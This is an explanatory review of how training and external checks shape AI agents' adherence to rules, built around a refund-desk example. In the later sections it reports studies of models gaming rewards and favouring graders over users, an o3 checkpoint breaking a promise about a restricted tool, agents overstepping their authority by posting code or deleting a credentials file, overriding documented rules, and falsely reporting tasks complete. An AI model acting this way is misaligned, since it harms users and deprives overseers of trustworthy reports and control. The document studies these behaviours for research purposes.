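Almost all large language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers for each token they output. A transformer can therefore take only the same number of consecutive steps before the next token, whether the question is easy or hard. When it writes down an intermediate result, it gets another pass with that result as part of the input.

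William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how much this matters for transformers whose numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the input. In a single pass, such a transformer can solve only problems in TC0, a class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve in parallel. Most theorists believe that this class excludes some easy problems that must be solved step by step, such as tracking the state of certain simple machines through a long series of changes. If the transformer can write out a number of intermediate steps that is polynomial in the length of the input, it can solve every problem that a conventional computer solves in polynomial time. In principle, then, a transformer that can write out enough steps can carry out the refund rule or any other program that runs in polynomial time.

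These theorems establish that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them or that a model that has learned a procedure will use it when asked. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies a task where both problems arise. The task is parity, which means multiplying a row of numbers that are each +1 or −1. A shallow transformer can represent parity for a row of any length. But parity is hard to learn from rows and answers alone, because changing any one number flips the answer and a partly correct method does no better than guessing. Researchers believe the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the length of the row. Learning becomes easy if the examples include the running product.

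The team trained small transformers from scratch on a mixture of short and long answers:

```
row:           −1  +1  −1  −1  +1
short answer:  −1
long answer:   −1  −1  +1  −1  −1
```

In one set of runs, the rows had 50 numbers and a quarter of the answers were long. After about ten million examples of next-token prediction, the models still gave short answers under greedy decoding and were right about half the time, no better than chance. The team then switched to reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on the final number. Accuracy rose to 100% after very few further examples, and the typical answer grew from one number to 50.

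The models had already learned the long method during pretraining. Sampled at a temperature of 1, they gave long answers a quarter of the time, the same proportion as in the training text, and those answers were correct. The other three quarters were short guesses, half of which were right, so overall accuracy was 62.5%.

Greedy decoding hid the skill because it always picks the likeliest next token, and when long answers were rare in the training text, that token ended the answer. Let p be their share. A long answer begins with the first number in the row. A short answer begins with the parity, which the model can only guess and which matches that first number half the time. After that number, stopping has a weight of (1 − p)/2 and continuing has a weight of p, so stopping is likelier whenever p is below one third. Tsilivis and colleagues found this threshold in their transformers and proved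 it for a simpler model.

Suppose each round of training fits the model to only its correct answers. All the long answers are correct, but only half of the short ones are, so each round doubles the odds of a long answer. Starting from 25%, one round raises the share of long answers to 40%, which is past the threshold. Even if only one answer in 1,000 were long at the start, nine rounds would be enough to pass it.

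This is good evidence that a reward can quickly overcome a habit that is common in the training text. The evidence is limited to training text that contained correct worked examples, and reinforcement learning sometimes failed when it began too early, although the answers still got longer. Prediction alone eventually succeeded when the rows had only 11 or 12 numbers. The team saw the same pattern when it trained GPT-2 models to multiply and Llama 3 models to solve school and competition mathematics problems, again with mixtures of short and long answers.

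At the refund desk, the long answer is one in which the clerk writes "that's 34 days since purchase" before deciding. If only a minority of clerks do this but they decide correctly more often, rewarding the agent for correct decisions will make it count the days more often, even if nobody rewards counting.

### How much depends on the starting model

Chess is less clear-cut than parity, which has one good method that the training text demonstrated. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games from the website Lichess. They then trained the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, and finally used reinforcement learning on puzzles. A model received a reward of 1 if it found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise.

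The better a model predicted human games, the better it solved puzzles after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models that had been trained on more of these games also improved faster during reinforcement learning. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. So the first objective had a lasting effect here, but the effect was better problem solving rather than the pull towards likely answers that McCoy and colleagues measured.

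Reinforcement learning substantially raised the share of puzzles that a model solved in one attempt. In the larger models, it barely changed the share they solved at least once in 16 attempts, and occasionally lowered it slightly. Much of the improvement therefore came from more reliably solving puzzles that the model could already solve sometimes. That reliability would still be valuable to a shop, which gets one attempt at each refund.

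On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves the model already tended to make. On hard ones, it sometimes led the model to make correct moves that had been nearly absent, though it also reinforced some wrong moves. *Select and Improve* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning can match different problems to different strategies from the pretraining data, and that this selection sometimes contributes more than improving the strategies themselves.

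McCoy and colleagues conjectured that pretraining would matter most because it made up most of training. Developers now do far more reinforcement learning than they did then. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) compares the two stages in GPU-hours, the time that processors spend on each. For DeepSeek-R1, in January 2025, reinforcement learning took about 5% as many GPU-hours as pretraining. For Beam, a model from October 2026, it took more than 1.7 times as many. Lambert cautions that GPU-hours overstate the shift, because processors do less arithmetic per hour when generating answers, which takes up much of reinforcement learning. A stage's share of computing also doesn't measure its influence on behaviour. But McCoy and colleagues' reason for expecting pretraining to matter most no longer holds for models like Beam.

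### What remains of the prior

When developers use reinforcement learning, they often subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Write π₀(y) for the probability that the starting model gives to an answer y, π(y) for the new probability and r(y) for the reward. Training then tries to maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty and KL is the same divergence as in the pretraining loss. The best possible policy, meaning the best set of probabilities, is

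π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to one. To see this, substitute the formula back into the objective, which becomes β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). The first term is fixed, and the second is smallest when π equals π*.

The result has the same shape as Bayes' rule. The starting probability acts as the prior, and the exponential of the reward takes the place of the likelihood. For any two answers a and b,

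new odds of a over b = old odds × exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If the two answers earn the same reward, training leaves their relative odds unchanged. If the starting model favours a wrong answer by 1,000 to 1, the right answer's reward must be higher by β × ln 1,000, or about 6.9β, for the two to become equally likely. For the right answer to be favoured by 1,000 to 1, its reward must be higher by about 13.8β.

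Suppose that a correct refusal earns 1 and a forbidden refund earns 0. The best policy would then grant this many forbidden refunds in 10,000 late requests:

| Starting model | Before | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants 2% of late refunds | 200 | 75 | 1.4 | 0.01 |
| Grants 60% (hospital stay) | 6,000 | 3,556 | 100 | 0.7 |
| Favours granting by 1,000 to 1 | 9,990 | 9,973 | 8,708 | 434 |

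With a weak penalty, later training almost eliminates an ordinary habit and makes even a majority habit rare, but a very strong habit can persist. This would be consistent with OpenAI's o1 still decoding unlikely sentences less accurately than likely ones, although nobody has shown that a persistent habit is the reason.

Developers can also drop the penalty. The objective is then highest for any policy that gives all its probability to the best-rewarded answers, however unlikely they were at the start. Nothing in the objective says how to divide the probability among equally good answers, so that depends on the course of training. In the simplest model, each answer has its own adjustable score, which changes at a rate equal to

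probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

When two answers are equally correct, reinforcement learning raises the probability of the one the model already gives more often faster than the other, so the model's original preference grows. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* calls this "rich-get-richer" and concludes that the solution a model learns can depend heavily on the strategies it tries first.

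Rare answers are also hard to reinforce, with or without a penalty, because training can reward only what the model produces. If the right answer has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 attempts have about a 1% chance of producing it at least once. The starting model therefore limits which answers training can reinforce in practice.

### A reward is only a check

The main objection to this view follows from the formula. Training overrides the prior only where right and wrong actions receive different rewards, and a specification covers more cases than any set of graded examples. If no training case includes a customer who was in hospital, no reward directly penalizes the habit of making an exception for one. A grader can also measure the wrong thing. If it reads only the agent's final message, it gives the same reward to a correct refusal and to a refusal sent after the agent secretly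 issued a refund.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes training models with reinforcement learning in four games that had deliberate loopholes, such as a chance to tamper with the reward or to grade their own work. The models often learned to exploit these loopholes without being instructed to.

A model might go further and learn to aim at the grader's approval in general, which is called reward-seeking. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeker behaves just like a model that does what its developers intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a joint project of OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish the two.

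Researchers changed what models believed about the grader by training them further on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy of a model was trained on texts in which the grader preferred Python code written with list comprehensions and users preferred for-loops. A second copy was trained on texts with these preferences reversed. If the first copy then writes comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30% of the time, the difference of 40 percentage points measures how much the model favors the grader's preference over the user's. With only one copy, an increase in comprehensions might come simply from training on so much text about them.

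The team applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. Later versions favoured the grader more than earlier ones, even against the stated wishes of users or developers. When the conflict was between two other authorities, the gap stayed small. The team also checked the method on a model that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on its rewards. That model's gap in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

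The same pattern appeared in a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then could finish its task only by using it. What the model believed the grader rewarded had a much larger effect on whether the late version of o3 kept its promise than on whether the early version did. Both versions were unfinished, so the result doesn't establish how the released o3 behaves, but it shows that training on rewards can strengthen a separate tendency to depart from instructions, one that has little to do with how often people write "30 days".

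### Better checks and more variety

Defenders of later training can reply that these are faults in particular graders and training sets, and that developers can fix them. The refund desk favours their argument because a program can generate any number of requests, with different limits, dates, excuses and tones, and check the payment records against the correct decisions. An agent trained on limits from 1 to 60 days would be unlikely to default to 30.

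Most instructions are harder to check, but there is some evidence that good training can carry over to new situations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded models for traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic situations from health, science and education. This broadly improved results on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve.

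However, *Physics of RL*, which describes a toy mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. In each training environment, a model can either learn a local trick or reason about what the grader will reward. A local trick helps mainly in the environment where the model learned it, whereas practice at reasoning about graders may help everywhere. As the number of environments grows, reward-seeking can therefore become dominant even if it was very rare at first. This happens only if reward-seeking is advantageous on average and carries over to new environments at least as well as local tricks do. The toy model also assumes that getting better at a task in the ordinary way doesn't help a reward-seeker do it, an assumption its author considers unrealistic.

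Arguments of this kind have so far been mostly qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a way to test them. It presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and the team checked the framework on different models and training set-ups.

One reader of *Physics of RL* pointed out that arithmetic probably carries over well too, though it isn't reward-seeking. The same is true of reading and applying a supplied rule. If graders in many environments can be fooled, reward-seeking gets more reward than rule-following, and training across varied environments should help it spread. If graders reliably check what the agent did against the rule, both strategies get the same reward, and the rewards alone don't determine which one the model learns.

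## The case that incomplete instructions are the main problem

A grader can check an agent's decision against a rule only if the rule settles the case. Some researchers and engineers think agents seldom get such a rule. People give them a sentence or two that leaves many cases open, so a machine that executed those sentences exactly would also go wrong. *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on AI coding, points out that ordinary programming has always had this problem. Engineers build on other people's code, relying mostly on a short description and many unwritten assumptions. With a language model, the machine has to guess what the person wants.

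### What the refund sentence leaves open

The instruction "Refund only unopened items returned within 30 days" has gaps that become obvious once customers write in. Suppose someone buys a kettle on 1 March, receives it on 5 March and posts it back on 2 April. That is 32 days after purchase but 28 days after delivery, and the instruction doesn't specify which date counts. It is also unclear whether "returned" means the day the customer posts the parcel or the day it reaches the warehouse. If the kettle was a gift, both the buyer and the recipient might expect the money. If it arrived broken, the customer had to open the box to find out, so the rule excludes the customer with the best claim. The instruction also leaves out whether anyone may grant exceptions.

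Five open questions with two possible answers each allow 32 different programs, all defensible readings of the sentence. They agree on most requests, but an interpreter can run only one, so whoever writes the code has to choose. If the owner meant 30 days from delivery, the earlier three-line program will wrongly refuse the customer who posted the kettle on 2 April.

The owner could write a fuller specification, but *The Specification Spectrum* warns that writing one for a messy real application is often harder than writing the program.

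### Guessing what people usually mean

Prediction training helps here, because a model that has learned to continue people's conversations has also learned a good deal about what they mean by short instructions. If nine shops in ten count from delivery, the model can guess that this one does too, which an interpreter cannot do. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that models inferred unstated requirements by default 41.1% of the time. These guesses were fragile, since prompts that left requirements out were twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording.

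Guesses based on common usage also concentrate errors at the shops with unusual rules. If one shop in ten counts from the purchase, an agent that always assumes delivery will get all of that shop's borderline requests wrong, rather than a tenth of them at every shop. The owner of that shop may not know that other shops do it differently.

Something similar happens with research agents, which search for sources and write long answers with citations. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected 203 cases in which junior researchers had rewritten a question after seeing an agent's answer. In 176 of them, the final version added information, usually a limit on time or place, a precise technical term, or a preference about the answer. They then removed such details from benchmark questions and gave both versions to three agents.

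The answers to the vaguer questions met the original need less well, but their citations supported their claims about as often as those in answers to the original questions. The agents also took their search terms less from the user's question and more from words that appeared in neither the question nor anything they had retrieved. Wen and colleagues think these words came from what the models had learned in training. If so, the agents filled the gaps in the questions with plausible continuations and gave well-sourced answers to somewhat different questions.

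### Requirements that only the project reveals

Common usage can't supply a missing requirement that depends on local facts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives*, give the example of an online checkout that keeps timing out. The owner asks an agent to add a module that retries the payment. But the logs show that when a payment times out, it has usually gone through and only the response was lost, so an agent that follows the request exactly will charge customers twice.

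Liu and colleagues distinguish the stated requirements, which the user puts in the instruction, from the true requirements, which the finished work has to meet whether or not the user knows about them. The inferred requirements are the agent's working estimate of the true ones. Liu and colleagues define outcome alignment as delivering work that meets all the true requirements while the stated ones are incomplete. To do this, the agent has to treat the instruction as evidence about the goal and look for the rest of the evidence in the project.

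Annotators read 100 conversations between users and coding agents, with an average of 17 user messages each, to find out how common such gaps are. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out requirements that later proved necessary. Users added useful requirements later in those conversations, and the annotators judged that an agent could have inferred 52% of these before the user stated them. Those inferences could draw on evidence that appeared during the work, such as error messages, so a careful agent might not have found half of the missing requirements at the start. For the other 48%, the agent would have had to ask the user or wait to be told.

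The team then built a benchmark of 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks. Each has five true requirements, which the team fixed in advance and which software checks. An agent can discover all five from the project's code, records or test runs, but the short opening instruction covers at most two. The team compared three set-ups:

- **Full:** the instruction states all five requirements.
- **Partial:** the agent gets the short instruction and a prompt to treat the owner's messages as evidence.
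- **Literal:** the agent gets the short instruction and a prompt to do only what it explicitly requests.

After a failed delivery, a simulated owner describes one visible consequence, such as a customer charged twice, without naming the rule behind it. In the Partial and Literal set-ups, the agent can deliver up to four times. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the work met all five requirements.

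| Model | Full, first delivery | Partial, first delivery | Literal, first delivery | Partial, by fourth delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1 | 10.9 | 3.1 | 29.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 68.8 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60.9 | 3.1 | 0.0 | 23.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 75.0 | 21.9 | 3.1 | 59.4 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 81.3 | 28.1 | 10.9 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.3 | 25.0 | 18.8 | 60.9 |
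| GLM-5.3-Flash | 78.1 | 10.9 | 9.4 | 31.3 |
| MiMo-v2.6-Flash | 82.8 | 18.8 | 6.3 | 45.3 |

When the instruction was partial, the share of first deliveries that met every requirement fell by between 53 and 67 percentage points for all eight models. A delivery that met four requirements out of five counted as a failure on this measure. The average share of requirements met fell by less, between 23 and 43 points.

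The same models did well on the same tasks when the instruction was complete, which is good evidence that missing requirements, rather than a lack of programming skill, caused most of the failures. The Literal results also fit the claim that exact execution would fail. But the team deliberately built tasks in which a literal reading isn't enough, so these results can't show how often that happens in ordinary work.

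In an audit of 100 failed Partial runs, the main fault in 72 was that the agent mishandled evidence about the true requirements. In 25, it replaced a rule documented in the project with one of its own and kept defending it. In another 21, a test the agent had run printed the violation, but the agent never fixed it. Better instructions would probably have prevented many of these failures, but incomplete instructions don't fully explain why an agent would override a documented rule. Requiring agents to investigate and write a plan before changing anything didn't raise the success rate of any of the three models tested this way.

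### Doing more than the user allowed

An agent that looks beyond its instructions can also do things the user didn't authorize. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. The team, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and UNC-Chapel Hill, defines authority as the scope the user grants through the instruction, regardless of what the agent is technically able to do or whether any harm follows.

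For each task, an "authorization contract" records the instruction, what counts as completing it, and specific actions that go beyond it. In one case, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum. The agent exceeds its authority by posting the user's sensitive code there from the user's account, then completes the task by reporting the correct fix.

The team began with 44 documented cases of agents overstepping and expanded them into 286 tasks in ten areas, including finance, travel and healthcare. Each task contains a pressure to overstep, such as a vague instruction, a phrase with two meanings, a tempting item next to the relevant ones, or a malicious message planted by an outsider. The agent can always finish without overstepping, and it can ask a simulated user, who answers only when contacted. The team ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in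 three harnesses (the software that runs the model's loop), for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of the runs.

| Model | Exceeded authority | At low effort | At high effort | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.4% | 17.0% | 13.9% | 95.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.9% | 16.2% | 19.6% | 95.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19.6% | 19.7% | 19.6% | 83.1% |
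| GLM 5.3 | 23.7% | 24.1% | 23.2% | 94.8% |

More reasoning helped GPT-5.6 Sol a little and made Claude Sonnet 5 a little worse. In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led to more overstepping than malicious messages did (23.5% versus 17.6%).

The 19.2% figure is not an estimate for everyday use, because every task includes a temptation. It could also be too low for these tasks, because the judge looked only for the actions listed in each contract. Vaguer requests can produce much higher rates. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested coding agents on underspecified requests to manage computer systems, and between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs crossed at least one boundary.

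### Why the findings pull in opposite directions

An agent fails Liu and colleagues' benchmark if it does only what the user wrote, and fails Zhang and colleagues' benchmark if it does more than the user allowed. Suppose a shop owner has authorised an agent to give refunds only for unopened items. A customer reports that a kettle arrived broken, and the agent infers that the owner would want to refund it. The agent may well be right about what the owner wants, but sending the money exceeds its authority. Training agents to take more initiative could fix the first kind of failure and worsen the second.

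How much initiative an agent takes is only part of the problem, though, because the same model can fail to infer enough in one task and presume too much in another. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was tested in both studies, lost 53 points in one by missing requirements and overstepped in 15% of runs in the other.

Distinguishing inferred restrictions from inferred permissions would partly reconcile the findings. Inferring that nobody should pay twice limits how the agent does a job it already has, while inferring that it may post on a forum gives it a new power. An agent could infer restrictions freely but wait for explicit permission before doing anything new. This rule would handle the checkout and the forum, and the agent would leave the decision about the broken kettle to the owner. Neither benchmark tests the rule, since the tasks that hide requirements carry no separate penalty for overstepping.

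### Asking

Asking is worthwhile when a wrong guess would cost more than the question. Let p be the probability that the agent's guess is right, L the loss from a wrong decision and c the cost of asking. If n requests depend on the same answer, the agent should ask when

n × (1 − p) × L > c

An agent that is 90% sure about a single 40-euro refund should ask if the question costs less than 4 euros. If 500 future refunds depend on whether the 30 days start at delivery, asking the owner once is worth up to 2,000 euros. So questions about the rule are nearly always worth asking, if the agent notices them.

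Agents often don't notice gaps in their instructions in time. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs in which they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. That is only a correlation, and among the agents that both overstepped and asked something, 68% asked only after the first breach. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) found that agents writing database queries often stopped asking questions while ambiguities remained. Making them ask more improved the results, but when they asked ten questions per query, only about half addressed a known ambiguity, and users couldn't answer nearly two of the ten.

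Training can make a model's clarifying questions more useful. Li, Wu and Meng used reinforcement learning to teach models when and how to ask, after finding that models only prompted to clarify either asked about every query or asked vague questions (*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, 2026). In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to clarify programming tasks matched GPT-5's performance while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

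Clarifying questions seem to help an agent find missing requirements more than they prevent overreach. Even with good answers, the agent may violate constraints. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that clarifying an unclear goal would raise task completion by about 15 percentage points but would do little to reduce constraint violations.

### Stating a default

An agent can also choose an interpretation, state it and carry on. This takes the user less effort than answering a question, but the evidence for it is poor. Wen and colleagues found that research agents that stated an assumption lost more quality than agents that noticed nothing missing in three of four conditions. This may be because agents notice only the larger gaps, which are also the hardest to fill by guessing. Stating the assumption probably did no harm in itself.

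A stated default is most useful when someone can correct it before it matters. A researcher can read "I assumed you meant Europe" and ask for another draft. But if a refund agent tells a customer that it counts the refund window from delivery and then sends the money, the owner has no chance to object first.

### Separating goals from permissions

The most promising results come from telling the agent what it may touch separately from what it should achieve. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a request to tidy a folder in which one old file held the only copy of a company's database credentials. Three of four agents deleted that file. In paired tests with the coding agent Claude Code, removing the explicit statement of scope raised the rate of overstepping from 0% to 17.1% with one model and from 3.9% to 15.8% with another. When the team also varied other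 features of the tasks, the effect for the first model shrank to 2.6 percentage points, so the size of the benefit depends heavily on the task.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 requests, such as deleting old files or cancelling jobs. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions that the agents attempted, 132 broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor any tool's output, so the agents could not have read them. A thoughtful colleague might still have guessed some of these rules, such as leaving other people's files alone.

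The team then added one sentence to each request, limiting the agent to objects with a particular owner, location and project. In 384 reruns, no agent attempted an out-of-scope action. In this experiment, the limits also helped the agents reach the goal. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for OpenAI's Codex and from 21% to 49% for Alibaba's Qwen Code.

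These sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, so they were complete and correct. Yang, Zhou and colleagues did not test partial or mistaken ones, and a real user might not know all the limits. But a permission can cover cases that its author never thought of, because it can exclude everything it doesn't mention. The shop's owner could write that the agent may refund unopened items to the original buyer if the customer posts them within 30 days of delivery, and must pass every other request to a person. That rule covers the gift, the broken kettle and the hospital stay without mentioning them, although someone then has to answer those customers.

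## The case for keeping the specification outside the model

If the model applies a rule itself, the rule is only text in a prompt, even if it covers every case. Many engineers would therefore let the model propose an action and use exact software to decide whether to allow it. For example, the model drafts a refund from the customer's message, and a few lines of ordinary code check the date before any money moves. The result of that check doesn't depend on whether the model follows rules, follows habit or has learned to produce what a grader rewards.

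The guarantee this provides depends on what the software checks. From weakest to strongest, the software can restrict the form of the output, run a program the model wrote, test whether a task's requirements hold, or verify every step of a proof.

### Ruling out tokens

Constrained decoding restricts a model's output as the model writes it. An engineer describes the permitted outputs in a grammar, and software uses the grammar to track which tokens could legally come next. Before each token is drawn, the software sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they sum to one. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises that this technique produces valid JSON (a common format for data that programs exchange), with the right type of value in each field and no required fields missing. In a call such as `refund(order=5121, amount=39.90)`, it ensures that the amount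 is a number, but not that order 5121 belongs to the customer requesting the refund.

Even the formal guarantee is limited. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) explains that any output the model completes will fit the grammar, but the model might never finish, and the output might be wrong. In *Brief Is Better* (2026), constrained decoding stopped two small models from inventing function names, but when they answered without reasoning first, they still called the wrong existing function 24.5% and 9.5% of the time.

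A mask can also remove the best action. Suppose the refund agent has found two kettles under the customer's name and should ask which one the customer means. The model gives "refund" a probability of 0.6, "ask" 0.3 and "deny" 0.1, but the engineer who wrote the format allowed only "refund" and "deny". The software then divides the two remaining probabilities by their sum, 0.7.

| Action | Model alone | Format omits "ask" | Date check removes "refund" |
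|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0 |
| ask | 0.30 | 0 | 0.75 |
| deny | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

Every output now has a valid form, and the agent never asks. The last column shows a better use of the same technique. If ordinary code calculates from the shop's records that 34 days have passed, it can remove "refund" for this request and leave the other two options. The mask then enforces the 30-day limit, but it relies on that code to count the days.

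Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove when a mask is safe. With the same prompt and the same prior reasoning, the probability of the correct answer becomes

original probability ÷ (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where each Z is the total probability that the model gave to the permitted tokens at that step. No Z exceeds 1, so the correct answer can't become less likely, provided the grammar allows it. If "refund" is correct in the example, its probability rises from 0.6 to 0.86. If "ask" is correct, it falls from 0.3 to zero. Engineers have often blamed masks for making models reason worse, but when Nguyen and colleagues compared like with like on open models, masking matched or improved accuracy. The losses came mainly from changes to the prompt and the requested format.

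A mask distorts the model's output more when Z, the total probability the model assigns to the allowed outputs, is smaller. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls this quantity the feasible mass. If the model assigns 98% to "ask", 1.5% to "refund" and 0.5% to "deny", a format that leaves out "ask" produces a refund three times in four.

Masking one token at a time also changes the relative probabilities of valid outputs. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which 17 strings of five binary digits are valid: 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. A model with no preference among strings gives each first digit a probability of one half, and the mask allows both. After a 0, the mask allows only more 0s, so the model produces 00000 half the time instead of once in 17.

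Adding "ask" to the grammar may not fully restore the model's ability to ask. Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, gave small Qwen3 models lists of ten tools and restricted their output to the ten names plus "None". For the smallest model in English, correct tool choices rose from 16.5% with free text that stopped after one line to 43.0% with the restriction, but correct refusals fell from 59.0% to 35.5%. One possible reason is that a model that would have written "The answer is None" can't begin with "The", so the probability of that sentence shifts to the outputs the grammar allows. The models had at most 4 billion parameters, so stronger ones may lose far fewer correct refusals.

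In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) describe a different fault, which appeared in a working product. Several open models stopped calling tools when engineers also required the reply to be JSON, because the mask that enforced the format blocked the tokens that begin a tool call. A refund agent with this fault couldn't look up an order and might have to invent the order number. The remedy was to let the model use its tools first and apply the format only to the final reply.

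### Running a program that the model wrote

A model can also write a program and leave the calculation to an interpreter, so the result is exactly what the program computes. Coding agents already gain a lot from this, as in the tests where they wrote Python to generate Brainfuck. But running the program doesn't show whether it expresses the question correctly.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *The Fusion of Large Language Models and Formal Methods*, give an example of a model writing an incomplete specification. A user wants a day when three people can meet. David is free on Monday or Tuesday, Emma on Tuesday or Wednesday, and Alex on Tuesday or Thursday. The model translates this into constraints for Z3, a solver that looks for values satisfying a set of logical formulas. Its first version requires each person to be free on at least one of their days and all three to share a day. It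 omits the constraints that David is busy on Wednesday and Thursday, Emma on Monday and Thursday, and Alex on Monday and Wednesday. Z3 could therefore make everyone free on Monday and correctly report that Monday satisfies the formulas. Adding the missing constraints leaves only Tuesday.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues suggest having other models criticise the formulas, generating test cases, and feeding the solver's errors back to the model. These steps make a faithful translation more likely but don't guarantee one.

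For the refund desk, the main benefit is that the model needs to write the program only once. If it decides 10,000 requests itself, a polite or desperate customer could sway it on any of them. If it writes the three-line function instead, the owner can read the function before the first customer arrives. The drawback is that errors become systematic. A program with `< 30` in place of `<= 30` refuses every customer who returns a kettle on day 30. But one test is enough to find that mistake, and the correction applies to every later request.

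*The Specification Spectrum* recommends property-based testing, in which an engineer states a property that should hold for every input and software checks it on thousands of random inputs, so the tests need not rely on hand-picked examples. One property might be that a customer who is refused a refund can never get one by waiting another day. A program that refuses every refund also has this property, so the owner would need to test at least one other property.

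The interpreter also can't guarantee that its inputs are correct. The shop's database can supply the purchase date, but the model may have to decide from a rambling message whether the customer opened the box. If it fills in the wrong value, the program will still apply the rules to it.

### Checking the task before an action counts

Agents also do work that no single function computes, such as building a web page or handling a booking from start to finish. The agent usually decides when such work is finished. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Who Holds the Pen?*, measured how reliable those decisions were on SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks in which agents use tools to produce files and other work. Seven models satisfied between 79.6% and 86.4% of the 509 requirements that the team extracted from the instructions. The agents claimed completion at a rate 28.7 to 37.9 percentage points above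 the official pass rate.

The three strongest models reported completing every task, including the 29% to 38% that they failed. The gap between their reported and actual completion rates equals their failure rate, and their reports cannot be used to tell successes from failures.

Under SpecHarness, the team's remedy, the agent no longer decides whether its task is complete. Before a run, a model turns the visible instructions into a list of obligations, each linked to the sentence it came from. An obligation becomes binding only if it is mandatory and a tested piece of software can check it. Requirements such as "make it look professional" remain advice. The agent then works as usual, but only evidence from the checking software can mark an obligation as satisfied. The harness accepts the task only when every binding obligation has current evidence.

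The evidence has to be current because agents change work that has already passed a check. An agent might correctly link a script in a web page and then break the link in a later edit. The team deliberately made 248 changes of this kind. All of them left an outdated pass in force when there was no rule to expire old evidence, and none did once the rule was added.

This table shows the results on SkillsBench as percentages of tasks. "Wrongly accepted" means the run counted as complete but failed the official test.

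| Model | Passed, agent alone | Passed, with harness | Wrongly accepted, agent alone | Wrongly accepted, with harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71.3 | 85.1 | 28.7 | 6.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.0 | 81.6 | 31.0 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1 | 79.3 | 37.9 | 12.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 60.9 | 67.8 | 32.2 | 14.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.5 | 69.0 | 29.9 | 11.5 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 54.0 | 65.5 | 36.8 | 17.2 |
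| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.9 | 63.2 | 33.3 | 16.1 |
| Average | 61.1 | 73.1 | 32.8 | 12.8 |

With the harness, agents used 1.53 times as many tokens and took 1.24 times as long, not counting the preparation of the obligations. The comparison also favours the harness because agents using it received feedback on what had failed and could try again, while the agents on their own got no feedback. When the team let GPT-5.6 Sol keep the checks but removed the rule that only checked evidence could change the official record, its pass rate fell only from 85.1% to 81.6%, but wrong acceptances rose from 6.9% to 25.3%. So feedback probably explains most of the extra passes, and the rule explains why the harness rejects so much more of the failed work.

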